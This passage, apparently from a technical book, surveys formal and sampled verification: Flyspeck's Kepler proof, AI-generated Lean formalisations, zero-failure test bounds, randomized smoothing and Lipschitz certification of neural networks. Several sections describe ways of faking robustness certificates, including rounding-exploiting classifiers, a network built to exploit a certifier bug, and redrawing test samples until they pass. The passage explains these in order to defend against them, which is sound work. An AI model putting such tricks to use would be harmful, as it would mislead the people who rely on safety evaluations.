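Hales was not content with 99 percent certainty, so in January 2003 he announced a project to prove the conjecture formally, with a computer checking every step of the argument as well as the calculations. He called it Flyspeck and expected it to take 20 person-years. The project was finished on 10 August 2014. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017) is the official account and has 22 authors.

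Most of the work used HOL Light, a proof assistant with ten basic rules of inference and three axioms. Only its kernel, a few hundred lines of code, can create a theorem. Other programs can use any method to find a proof, but they have to pass every step through the kernel. A bug outside the kernel can therefore make a proof fail, but it should not let a false statement become a theorem.

The formal proof has four parts. One is the ordinary mathematical text. Another is a list of every "tame" graph, a diagram showing which balls in a possible counterexample are close together. A verified search through about two billion graphs found the 18,762 on the list. A third part shows that no arrangement of balls fits any of these graphs, by deriving a contradiction from each of 43,078 systems of linear inequalities.

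A small example from Hales and colleagues shows how such a contradiction works. Suppose that

x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6 and x ≥ 5.

Adding 1.42 times the second inequality to the first gives 2.42x ≤ 11.67. But x is at least 5, so 2.42x is at least 12.1. Finding a multiplier like 1.42 can be hard, and the project used ordinary software that rounds its numbers to do it. A special program then adjusted the multipliers to work exactly, and HOL Light only had to add up the inequalities, which took about 15 hours for all 43,078 systems.

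The remaining part, the nonlinear inequalities, took far longer. Most have the form "for every x in D, at least one of f₁(x), …, fₖ(x) is negative", where D is a box with at most six dimensions. When k is 1, this is a safety property with the sign reversed. The project split the several hundred inequalities into more than 23,000 by dividing up the boxes. Plain interval arithmetic would have needed an enormous number of pieces, so the project used Taylor forms. On [1, 2], for example, direct evaluation of x − arctan x gives [−0.11, 1.22], which includes both negative and positive numbers. The Taylor form gives [0.108, 0.927], which proves the function is positive.

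An informal program first searched for a good way to divide each box. HOL Light then verified the result without using the processor's floating-point arithmetic, so the outcome of every addition and multiplication was a theorem. This method is very slow compared with the original C++ code. The run took about 5,000 processor hours, or less than a week on 32 cores. A second run at Radboud University took 9,370 processor hours and gave identical results.

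Formalisation corrected hundreds of small errors. The most serious error was in the original proof of what Hales calls the main estimate, the most technically difficult part of the text. Hales, Harrison and colleagues had by then published a list of errata to the original in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. The project also found a bug in the Java program that had generated the graphs. By luck, the original proof never ran the faulty code, so the graphs it used were correct. But the bug caused an early draft of the revised proof to miss two graphs.

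So the referees' 99 percent certainty was too high if it meant that the written proof had no gaps, but about right if it meant that the approach worked. The worst error was also in the human part, which the *Annals* policy treats as safe and sends for traditional refereeing. Flyspeck formalised and certified a redesigned version rather than the 1998 proof itself, and Hales and colleagues say that they cannot vouch for the original text or its code.

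### What Flyspeck still asks us to trust

A certificate's trusted base is everything that must be correct for us to believe the certificate. Flyspeck's trusted base starts with the HOL Light kernel, which experts had studied closely. A different system, HOL Zero, also checked the main argument by replaying a recorded version of it.

The proof is weaker where its parts are joined. The project classified the graphs in Isabelle, and the statement of that result had to be translated into HOL Light by hand. Hales and colleagues consider this translation their greatest vulnerability to error. To derive the two billion graphs, Isabelle translated the search into an ordinary programming language, ran it and accepted the answer without checking each step, so the proof also relies on the translation into code and the compiler being correct. The nonlinear inequalities were proved in many separate sessions,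 which a modified version of HOL Light combined by accepting theorems from other sessions without re-proving them.

Even a perfect kernel does not guarantee that the project proved the right theorem. A person has to read the final statement and confirm that "packing", "ball" and π are defined correctly. To help, Hales and colleagues added an appendix of simple facts about these definitions. The auditor should also look for extra axioms. Mark Adams, who wrote the guide to auditing the project, advises assuming malicious intent, because somebody under pressure to finish might exploit a flaw in the system.

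This is a much smaller job than the twelve referees had. It needs little knowledge of sphere packing, and any trained user of the two proof assistants could do most of it.

### People who want more than a check, and people who settle for less

Not everyone thinks mathematics needs formal checking. The geometer Pierre Deligne told Szpiro, "I believe in a proof if I understand it." On this view, removing people from the review of proofs makes things worse, however reliable the machine is. This is a reasonable view of what makes a proof valuable, but it is less helpful to someone who needs to know whether an inequality is true. A reader can understand an argument well and still overlook a missing case, as Kempe's readers did for eleven years.

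At the other extreme, the combinatorialist Doron Zeilberger holds that computer proofs are more reliable than human ones. The record so far gives him some support, since the notable mistakes in both the four-colour and the Kepler proofs were in work done by hand. But people have been checking published text for much longer than published code, and the Java bug stayed harmless only because nothing triggered it. Zeilberger's claim is also much easier to accept for a program that uses integers or intervals than for one that uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic with no guarantee that the errors stay small.

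Mathematicians do publish computations that are not rigorous, and the number theorist Bjorn Poonen admits that he has published some himself. The *Annals* conditions are what one leading journal asks for when a theorem is important and much of the evidence is a computation. Mathematicians do not always work to that standard.

### Formal proofs written by AI

For two decades the main argument against formal checking was that it took too much work. Flyspeck took more than eleven years, and few theorems could justify that much time. This argument became much weaker in 2026.

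In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Mathematicians had expected the formalization to take years, and Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London had been leading a community effort since 2024. Dozens of agents running an Anthropic model wrote the proof in the proof assistant Lean in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Lean's main library of mathematics, and took about six billion tokens of model output to produce.

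Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom staff directed dozens of agents, which produced 43.1 million lines in 24 days. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* followed nine days after that announcement and covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

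The group theory project also tested the published literature and found 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof could not follow it. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, report a problem in a published argument for the theorem and took another route. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. This is better evidence for Zeilberger's view than anything in the older disputes, because about a hundred specialists had built the proof of the classification over decades and others had relied on it ever since.

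Nobody will read 13 million lines of Lean, and about 7 percent of the substantive lines in the Fermat proof are left over from failed attempts. This code is hardly surveyable by the *Annals* definition. It doesn't need to be, because Lean checks every step and people only have to do the kind of audit that Adams described for Flyspeck. Anthropic reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a comparison program confirmed that the theorem matches the statement in Lean's main library. Fermat's theorem is one line about whole numbers, so a reader can check the statement in a minute. Checking the statement of the classification takes longer, because it includes sixteen infinite families of groups of Lie type and 26 exceptional groups, each of which needs a correct definition.

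Formal proofs have become cheap to write. Anthropic's researchers also formalised a well-known theorem about sums of three primes in three days using three personal subscriptions. But large numerical computations still take a lot of computing time to run inside a proof assistant. Flyspeck's 5,000 hours went on arithmetic, and an AI system could reduce them only by finding a better method or a faster verified program.

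Buzzard expects automatic formalisation to reduce referees' work and make it possible to check mathematics written by language models, which people now do at great expense. Anthropic does not want formal proofs to replace readable explanations, but thinks formal proofs may be the only feasible way to keep up.

The *Annals of Mathematics* *Submission Guidelines* now require every manuscript to include a declaration of AI use. If an AI tool contributed an idea or a proof, the authors should describe the contribution and say where it appears in the paper. Only humans can be authors, and they must take full responsibility for the paper's correctness. The rule makes no exception for formal proofs, so mathematicians who submit millions of lines of formal proof that they have not read must still answer for the result. They can do so responsibly only if they have checked what the final theorem states,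 which axioms it uses, and which program accepted it.

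## Sampled checks: what testing finitely many inputs can establish

The *Annals* policy assumes that a computation covers every case the theorem needs, which most testing of AI systems does not do. Testers run the system on a limited number of inputs, see no failure, and want to conclude something about all the others. Such a sampled check can prove an exact statement, but only about probability.

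### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a share p of the inputs in D fail, and we draw N inputs independently. Each passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). If p is greater than ln(1/β)/N, this probability is below β. So after N passes and no failures we can state, with confidence 1 − β, that

p is at most ln(1/β)/N.

For 95 percent confidence β is 0.05, and since ln 20 is about 3, the bound is about 3/N.

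The confidence level describes the testing procedure, not the probability that a particular network is safe. If a hundred developers each run 1,000 test inputs on a network that fails on 0.3 percent of inputs, about five will see no failures.

The function g is negative on an interval about 0.0005 wide. The chance that 1,000 uniform samples all miss this notch is 0.9995^1000, or about 0.61. If they all miss, we can state with 95 percent confidence that g fails on at most 0.3 percent of [0, 1]. That statement is true, but a certificate that g is positive on all of [0, 1] would be false. We need about 6,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of hitting the notch, and we can calculate that number only because we already know the notch's width. A notch a tenth as wide would take 60,000 samples.

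Evenly spaced points do no better on their own. A grid with spacing 0.001 always misses the notch, which lies between 0.503 and 0.504, while a grid with spacing 0.0005 happens to have a point in it, at 0.5035. We need extra information about the function, such as a Lipschitz constant, to rule out failures between grid points.

The bound applies only to the distribution we sampled from, so it guarantees nothing if an adversary chooses the inputs or their distribution changes. For example, if the inputs in deployment are spread evenly between 0.503 and 0.504, g fails half the time.

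The bound's great advantage is that it does not depend on the number of dimensions. A thousand samples bound the failing share as tightly for an image of 3,072 numbers as for a single number, whereas splitting boxes is infeasible for such an image. But in high dimensions the failing share is a poor measure of danger. Suppose a classifier fails whenever all 3,072 numbers lie in the lower half of their permitted ranges. An attacker could easily find that region, but it makes up only about 10^−925 of the volume, so a random sample will almost certainly never land in it.

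### One failure in a billion hours

Butler and Finelli (1993), both at NASA, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how much testing it takes to establish a very low failure rate. Their example is a system that may fail with probability 10^−9 on a ten-hour mission, or about once in ten billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Under the zero-failure bound, even the looser target of one failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure for 95 percent confidence, or about 340,000 years.

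A program's failure rate falls as programmers fix its bugs, and Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend using data from six programs. For one of them, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program was reliable enough, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood also concludes, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are relatively modest. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level, but notes that showing ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

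Computers can run a small network much faster than real time, which weakens the argument. At ten inputs a second, Butler and Finelli's target allows about 2.8 failures in 10^15 inputs, so the bound requires roughly 10^15 passes. Hardware that ran the network a billion times a second would finish in under two weeks. But the inputs would have to follow the distribution that aircraft meet in flight. If the simulator leaves out a situation that arises once in a trillion inputs, the network could fail in that situation every time and still pass the test. Testers also have to decide whether each answer is correct, which Butler and Finelli note often makes testing slower than real time.

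### Guarantees for learned controllers

The zero-failure bound assumes that the samples played no part in choosing the system. If a developer trains a network until it passes 1,000 particular inputs, passing those inputs does not establish the bound for that network. This is a problem for controllers because engineers often use the same sampled data to build the argument that a controller is safe.

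Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, train a network V as a barrier. V must be at most 0 at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. Along a trajectory, it must also rise too slowly to reach the unsafe level within T steps. If every trajectory meets this last condition, the system is safe for T steps, but they can check it only on N sampled trajectories.

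Their solution is to count how many of the samples determined V. If training on just C of the N trajectories would have produced exactly the same V, the other N − C trajectories are almost a fresh test. The bound still needs a correction, because we identified the C trajectories only after seeing all the data. With 1,000 trajectories, C = 5 and 95 percent confidence, their formula gives a failure probability of at most about 1.5 percent. If V had been chosen before the samples were drawn, the bound would be 0.3 percent.

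This work belongs to the scenario approach, which replaces a condition on infinitely many states with the same condition at sampled ones. Its guarantees, also called PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantees, have two parts, a tolerated probability of violation and a confidence that the true probability is no higher. In their survey of the field, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) point out that these guarantees remain probabilistic even when the system is deterministic. The guarantees also typically require independent samples, each from a separate run, so the method mainly suits simulators.

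A barrier argument works only if its conditions hold wherever the system goes. Even if a sampled state is unlikely to violate them, many trajectories may pass through the few states that do. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) gives high confidence that the violating set is very small, but acknowledges that its bound on the chance of reaching the goal safely holds only if there are no violations. Rickard and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling whole trajectories, so their figure directly limits the chance that a new trajectory is unsafe.

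Two other papers treat systems with random disturbances whose distribution is unknown. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) distinguishes a guarantee for each fixed state from one that covers all states at once. If each state has its own small chance of a wrong bound, a controller that visits thousands of states may well reach one where the bound is wrong. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) extends the guarantee for all states to unlimited time by combining a guarantee that the system safely reaches a target set with the fact that it then stays there. The result still has a tolerated failure probability and a confidence level.

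A simpler method needs only a ranking. For example, it can score 99 test trajectories, with higher scores for worse behaviour, and take the 95th smallest score as a threshold. A new trajectory drawn in the same way is equally likely to take any of the hundred places in the ranking, so its score is within the threshold with probability at least 95 percent. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) uses this method to certify a neural controller. The guarantee doesn't require knowing the distribution of trajectories, but it holds only if future trajectories come from the same distribution as the test trajectories.

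### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also relies on samples, but its guarantee holds against an adversary because the tester supplies all the randomness. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the bound that later work builds on.

The smoothed classifier answers with the class that an ordinary one, the base classifier, chooses most often for noisy copies of an image x. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the winning class has a share p of the votes, with p above one half, the answer stays the same at every image within distance

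R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. For scale, a radius of 1 would let an attacker change a thousand pixel values by 8 brightness steps each. When an upper bound q on the runner-up's share is available, the formula becomes R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is the same thing if q is 1 − p.

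This works because moving x by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, which can take only a limited share of votes from the winning class. Among base classifiers that give that class a share p of the votes at x, the class loses the most votes when the classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to the move. Its share is then Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and this stays above one half as long as d is less than R. The argument requires no assumptions about the base classifier, so it applies to networks of any size.

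Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p. That bound has at most a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, and so does the certificate based on it. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, up to ten certificates could be false on average.

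The zero-failure bound also limits the radius. If all 100,000 votes agree, we can conclude only that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ. Certifying 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes 24 million.

In 2019 this was the only certified defence shown to be feasible on ImageNet, a large collection of full-sized photographs. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 percent of test images at radius 0.5 and for 12 percent at radius 3. These certificates apply to an ideal classifier that takes every possible noise value into account, but the actual program takes a vote over a limited sample. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can make the program decline to answer, even inside the certified radius, by choosing an image for which the vote is nearly tied.

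### False certificates from rounding

The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a one-line classifier that exploits this. It takes a single number x and returns class 1 if

(x − a) + a = x

on the computer, with a = 210/255, and class 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic it would always return 1. In floating-point arithmetic it returns 1 for practically every noisy copy of a, because a number that came from adding something to a usually survives having a subtracted and added back. But it returns 1 for only 46 percent of the noisy copies of 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, smoothing certifies class 1 within 1.26 of a, even though the smoothed answer at 0, only 0.82 away, is class 0.

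They then extended the trick to images by building a classifier from only linear layers and ReLU units. Smoothing certifies this classifier as correct at radius 3 on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, although each image has an adversarial example within distance 1. A company that knew the test images in advance could use such a network to fake its certificates.

Tiny rounding errors can do this because the proof needs the noisy copies of neighbouring images to overlap, as they do in exact arithmetic. On a computer, the last digits of a noisy value contain information about the number it started from. For a typical small image, Voráček and Hein could find another that differs by at most two brightness steps at each position, yet a noisy copy of the first has at most about a 2 × 10^−7 chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the second. A base classifier that uses those last digits can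 therefore treat the two images quite differently.

Their repair rounds every noisy value to a whole brightness step before the network sees it. The program draws the rounded values directly, rather than adding noise and then rounding. It uses random integers and probabilities computed to high precision, so the last digits no longer reveal anything. In the example above, the repaired method certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is correct. If the program reuses one set of noise for all images, each CIFAR-10 image takes 9.87 seconds with the repair, up from 9.82.

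The old and new certificates were almost identical on the ordinary networks that Voráček and Hein tested, so there is no sign that rounding had invalidated earlier results. As they rightly note, the lack of a counterexample does not prove the earlier certificates correct. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also attacked smoothed classifiers through rounding, but did not work out how the attack's success rate relates to the failures that smoothing already permits.

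Smoothing has since become more practical. The base classifier has to work on heavily noised inputs, which at first required special training. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes the usual way to avoid that training, which is to put a denoising program in front of an existing classifier. The guarantee remains valid because it doesn't depend on which base classifier is used. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports that diffusion models, the kind used to generate images, give state-of-the-art results as denoisers. It still defines the noise by an exact normal distribution, so Voráček and Hein's objection applies to any program that draws this noise in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

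The headline accuracy figures are estimates from samples too. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certifies 250 randomly selected ImageNet images at each of three noise levels. A percentage based on 250 images can easily be off by six points, even if every certificate is correct.

### Probabilistic proofs that a number is prime

The Miller–Rabin primality test is a sampled check that is more reliable than any of these. To find out whether n is prime, it picks smaller numbers at random and checks whether each is a "witness", a number for which a quick calculation proves that n is composite. A prime has no witnesses. If n is composite, at least three quarters of the smaller numbers are witnesses, such as twelve of the fourteen for 15. The chance that none of k random picks is a witness is then at most 1 in 4^k, which is below one in a billion for fifteen picks.

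This bound holds for every n, even one chosen by an adversary, as long as the picks are independent of n. No such theorem exists for a network, where a single bad input makes a safety property false and tests on all the other inputs may still pass. If we knew that any failure of g must fill at least 0.0005 of [0, 1], about 41,000 samples would reduce the chance of missing it to one in a billion.

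Mathematicians nevertheless refuse to count a Miller–Rabin result as a proof. Fallis (2002), in *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, finds no epistemic reason for this that satisfies him, meaning a reason to do with gaining knowledge or avoiding mistakes. Fear of error cannot be the reason, because mathematicians accept trial division, which proves that n is prime by dividing it by every number up to √n. This takes so many steps that a slip can be more likely than a composite number passing Miller–Rabin by chance. Nor can the reason be that conventional proofs give understanding, because trial division does not explain why n is prime either. Mathematicians may want a method that could not go wrong if carried out perfectly, but Fallis asks what they gain from that when nobody carries out methods perfectly.

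Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, replies that Fallis overlooked transferability, a property that matters to mathematicians as a community. A proof is transferable if an expert can become convinced just by considering its steps, without trusting the author. Miller–Rabin results are not transferable because, even if the author publishes the hundred numbers that failed to be witnesses, the reader cannot tell whether they were picked at random. A large composite number may have many non-witnesses, and the author could have searched for them. Fixing a public list in advance does not always help, because the author may be free to choose a composite number that passes the test on that list. Easwaran accepts that the results are reproducible, as experiments are, and leaves open whether mathematicians ought to demand more.

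Jackson (2009) thinks in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* that reproducibility is enough, because readers can run the test with their own random numbers, much as they fill the gaps in a sketched proof in their own way. Fallis grants in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* that his earlier work considered only individual mathematicians. Hamami raises a separate objection in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*. If the test lets me know that n is prime, I can deduce that the next number I draw will not be a witness. But this is like claiming to know that a lottery ticket will lose because the odds are long, and most philosophers deny that anyone can know that.

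Jackson seems right about primes, since a sceptical reader can make the chance of error as small as they like in a few seconds. For safety claims, too, the size of the error matters more than Hamami's distinction. Fallis quotes David Harel's joke that very probable answers will do for "petty, down-to-earth matters such as wealth, health, and survival", though not for mathematics. An engineer could reasonably accept a one-in-a-billion chance that a certificate is false. But Fallis's argument requires a proven error bound for the particular object being tested. A smoothing certificate has such a bound if the program handles rounding properly. Testing 1,000 inputs without finding a failure doesn't provide one for the claim that no failure exists.

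Easwaran's worry is more serious for AI systems than for primes, because the person reporting the test often wants the system to pass. A developer who tests g on 1,000 random inputs, and draws a new set whenever any input fails, will need fewer than two sets on average to get one with no failures. With 6,000 inputs per set, the average is only about twenty, and the published inputs would still look random.

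Anyone with access to the network can follow Jackson's advice and repeat the test. This works well for smoothing because, when the votes are unanimous, taking three times as many lowers the permitted chance of a false certificate from one in a thousand to one in a billion without reducing the radius. Repeating a sampled check of g guards against a dishonest report, but a reader who draws 1,000 fresh inputs still has a 61 percent chance of missing the notch.

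## Lipschitz bounds: when finitely many checks cover every point

A Lipschitz constant of a function is a number L such that the output changes by at most L times the change in the input. If we know one, finitely many checks can prove that the function is positive everywhere, because L limits how far the function can fall between the tested points.

### The covering argument

Suppose that every point of D lies within distance r of some checked point, and that f exceeds L·r at every checked point. Take any x in D, and let c be a checked point within r of it. Moving from c to x lowers f by at most L·r, so

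f(x) ≥ f(c) − L·r > 0.

This holds for every x, so f is positive on all of D.

The function f(x) = x² − x + 0.26 on [0, 1] has slope 2x − 1, which stays between −1 and 1, so its Lipschitz constant is L = 1. Suppose we check f at the 101 points 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 1. Every x in the interval is within 0.005 of a checked point, so f(x) is at most 0.005 below the value at that point. The smallest checked value is f(0.5) = 0.01, so f is positive on the whole interval.

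The points can be unevenly spaced. A checked point c covers everything closer to it than f(c)/L, so the check at 0, where f is 0.26, covers every x below 0.26. The points have to be close together only near 0.5. The mean value form of interval arithmetic is the same argument with a separate L for each box. The theory of delta-complete solvers, which answer questions about real numbers up to a tolerance delta, also uses the covering idea.

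For g, the sides of the notch have slope 40 and f adds at most 1, so L = 41 is a valid Lipschitz constant. Each of the 101 values would now have to exceed 41 × 0.005 = 0.205, and g(0.5) is only 0.01, so the check correctly fails. A finer grid can't produce a false certificate either. With L = 41, a value of about 0.01 is large enough only if the spacing is below 0.00049. The stretch where g is negative is slightly wider than that, so a grid point would land in it and the check would still fail.

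Now suppose we don't know L and estimate it as the steepest slope between neighbouring grid points. From 0 to 0.01, g falls from 0.26 to 0.2501, a slope of 0.99, and no other pair is steeper. The whole notch lies between 0.50 and 0.51, so it affects none of the 101 sampled values. The smallest of these, 0.01, exceeds 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00495, so we would falsely certify g. Doubling the estimate would not help, because 1.98 × 0.005 = 0.0099 is still below 0.01.

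An estimate of L from sampled slopes can be too low, which is the dangerous direction, but never too high, because the slope between two points cannot exceed the function's steepest slope. The estimate is also too low for f, whose true L is 1, although the certificate happens to be correct. The covering argument is a proof only if someone has proved that L is an upper bound.

### One check per image

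With many inputs, grids are as impractical as splitting boxes. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 numbers, and 101 values for each would make 101^784 grid points, a number with 1,572 digits. The same spacing also covers less. Each of the 784 numbers is within 0.005 of the grid, but the distance from an image to the nearest grid point can be 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. (Distance here is again the square root of the sum of the squared changes.)

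People who certify classifiers therefore check a single point. If D contains every image within distance ε of a photograph, the photograph alone covers D, with r = ε. Take f to be the margin, the top score minus the score of some other class. If

margin > L·ε

for every other class, the network gives the same answer throughout D. For the photograph with a margin of 0.7 between "cat" and "dog", L = 2 would rule out a change to "dog" at any distance below 0.35. Once somebody has computed the constants, each certificate takes one run of the network and a little arithmetic.

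A large margin guarantees nothing unless L is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on the same small colour picture. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the picture. A network built to have a small, known Lipschitz constant was guaranteed to keep the same answer out to a distance of 0.24.

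Randomized smoothing is a check of this kind. As Brau and colleagues explain, Φ⁻¹(p) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any base classifier, and dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by that constant gives the smoothing radius. Smoothing therefore combines a proven L with an estimated margin, and the chance that the estimate is too high is known.

### Bounding L from the weights

The standard way to prove an L for a network is to find a Lipschitz constant for each layer and multiply them. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. The matrix maps the difference between two inputs to the difference between their outputs, so its spectral norm is a Lipschitz constant for that step. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1. For the difference between two scores, the last layer's constant is the length of the difference between the two corresponding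 rows of its matrix.

This product can be much too large, because a change reaching a layer may not point in the direction that the layer stretches most. In the notch, for example, the first layer makes three copies of x, which lengthens a change by a factor of √3. The last layer combines the three units with weights 40, −80 and 40, a vector of length about 98. The product is about 170, although the slope of the notch never exceeds 40.

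The excess can multiply as layers are added, so certificates for an ordinary trained network are usually too small to be useful. Researchers therefore build the bound into training. Some add a penalty that pushes the spectral norms towards 1, and others restrict the weights so that no layer's norm can exceed 1. They also train the network to produce large margins. Murray notes that the most recent work applies Lipschitz certification to networks with a billion parameters.

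Language models are harder to bound because their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other. The slope therefore grows with the size of the input, and no single L holds for all inputs. Researchers have built substitutes for these layers that do have a constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network that uses attention) with certified radii comparable to those of ordinary image networks.

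The spectral norm of a large matrix M has to be approximated in steps. Power iteration starts with a vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. This turns v towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate of the norm is the length of Mv divided by the length of v. M cannot stretch any vector by a factor larger than its spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below, and stopping early gives an L that is too small.

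Gram iteration works on the matrix instead. It replaces M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm, and repeats this step several times. It then takes the square root of the sum of the final matrix's squared entries, which is never smaller than that matrix's spectral norm. Taking one more square root for each squaring gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of M, and this bound approaches the true value as the number of repetitions grows.

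Take the matrix that doubles the first of two numbers and leaves the second alone. Its spectral norm is 2.

| Steps | Power iteration from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Both methods are accurate after two steps, but only the Gram figures can be used in a proof. Power iteration can also get stuck, returning 1 at every step if it starts from (0, 1).

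### CLEVER, and why an estimate is not a bound

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER that uses sampling to estimate L, the steepest slope of the margin anywhere near the image. The score uses a correct theorem, which says that the answer can't change within a distance of the margin divided by L. To estimate L, CLEVER draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points around the image, computes the slope at each point and keeps the largest from each batch. It then fits a distribution with a finite upper end to the 500 maxima and uses that upper end as its estimate of L.

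This is a better estimate than the slope of 0.99 above, since the fitted upper end can exceed every slope in the sample. CLEVER would also detect the notch in g, because about 512 of 512,000 random points in [0, 1] would land on its steep sides. But if the notch were ten thousand times narrower and equally deep, all 512,000 points would miss it about 95 percent of the time.

The original experiments already included scores that were too high. For up to 25 percent of the test images on the large network Inception-v3, the CLEVER score exceeded the distance at which an attack had changed the network's answer. On the other two large networks, this happened for at most 4 percent. Weng and colleagues found that the excess was fairly small, but any excess makes a certificate false.

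Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". The paper's counterexample puts a staircase function in front of a fragile network, rounding each input to one of 255 levels per unit. The slope at a random point is then almost surely zero, so CLEVER rates the network as highly robust. CLEVER is only meant for functions with a Lipschitz constant, which a true staircase lacks, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with short, steep ramps. Shortening the ramps makes the probability that a sample lands on one arbitrarily small.

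Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that their score is for designers who know what their network contains and can therefore ignore the staircase when computing slopes. When the team computed slopes this way for a 121-layer network, adding a layer that rounds the input did not raise its scores. This handles a staircase the designer knows about, but the score is still an estimate rather than a bound, and a user with a good score can't tell whether the samples missed a steep region.

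CLEVER's estimates of L are often close to proven bounds. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compares the two and finds the estimates about 1 percent lower on average. On one network, however, CLEVER gave about 127 at a single point in training and less than 4 at all the others, and only the method that computes proven bounds showed that the 127 was wrong. A recent review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), still describes CLEVER as a way of estimating L by sampling. Such estimates may be good enough for comparing networks, but an L that is 1 percent too low can't support a proof.

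### A formally verified certifier

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, by James Tobler, Hira Taqdees Syeda and Toby Murray, describes a certifier with a proven L and proven code. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks whether code meets its specification. The specification requires that whenever the program certifies an answer, no input within ε of the original gets a different one. The program computes L by Gram iteration, using exact fractions. To keep the fractions manageable, it cuts intermediate results to 16 decimal places, bounds the error this causes and adds that bound to the result.

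The existing certifier, which had certified the tied scores [0, 0] at every radius, also computed too low an L for layers with very small weights, because its power iteration code added a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. Tobler and colleagues prepared a network to exploit this mistake and ran it on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The certifier reported that the network was both correct and robust at distance 1.58 on 98.42 percent of the images. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of these certified images.

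Verification barely reduced the number of certificates. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the Dafny program certified 95.74 percent of test images at distance 0.3, while the unverified code certified 95.76 percent. Attacks showed that the true figure is at most 97.46 percent. The main drawback was the time needed to compute L with exact fractions, which was 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. After that, each certificate took about 8 milliseconds.

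The Dafny proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms, such as the inequality that guarantees that Gram iteration gives an upper bound. A more serious limitation, which Tobler and colleagues point out, is that the specification describes a network computing with exact real numbers, while deployed networks round their results.

### False certificates from verified code

L is usually too large, so the certified radius is usually smaller than the true one, and the difference might absorb the rounding. Murray tested this on the certifier's three original networks, for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, running them in single precision.

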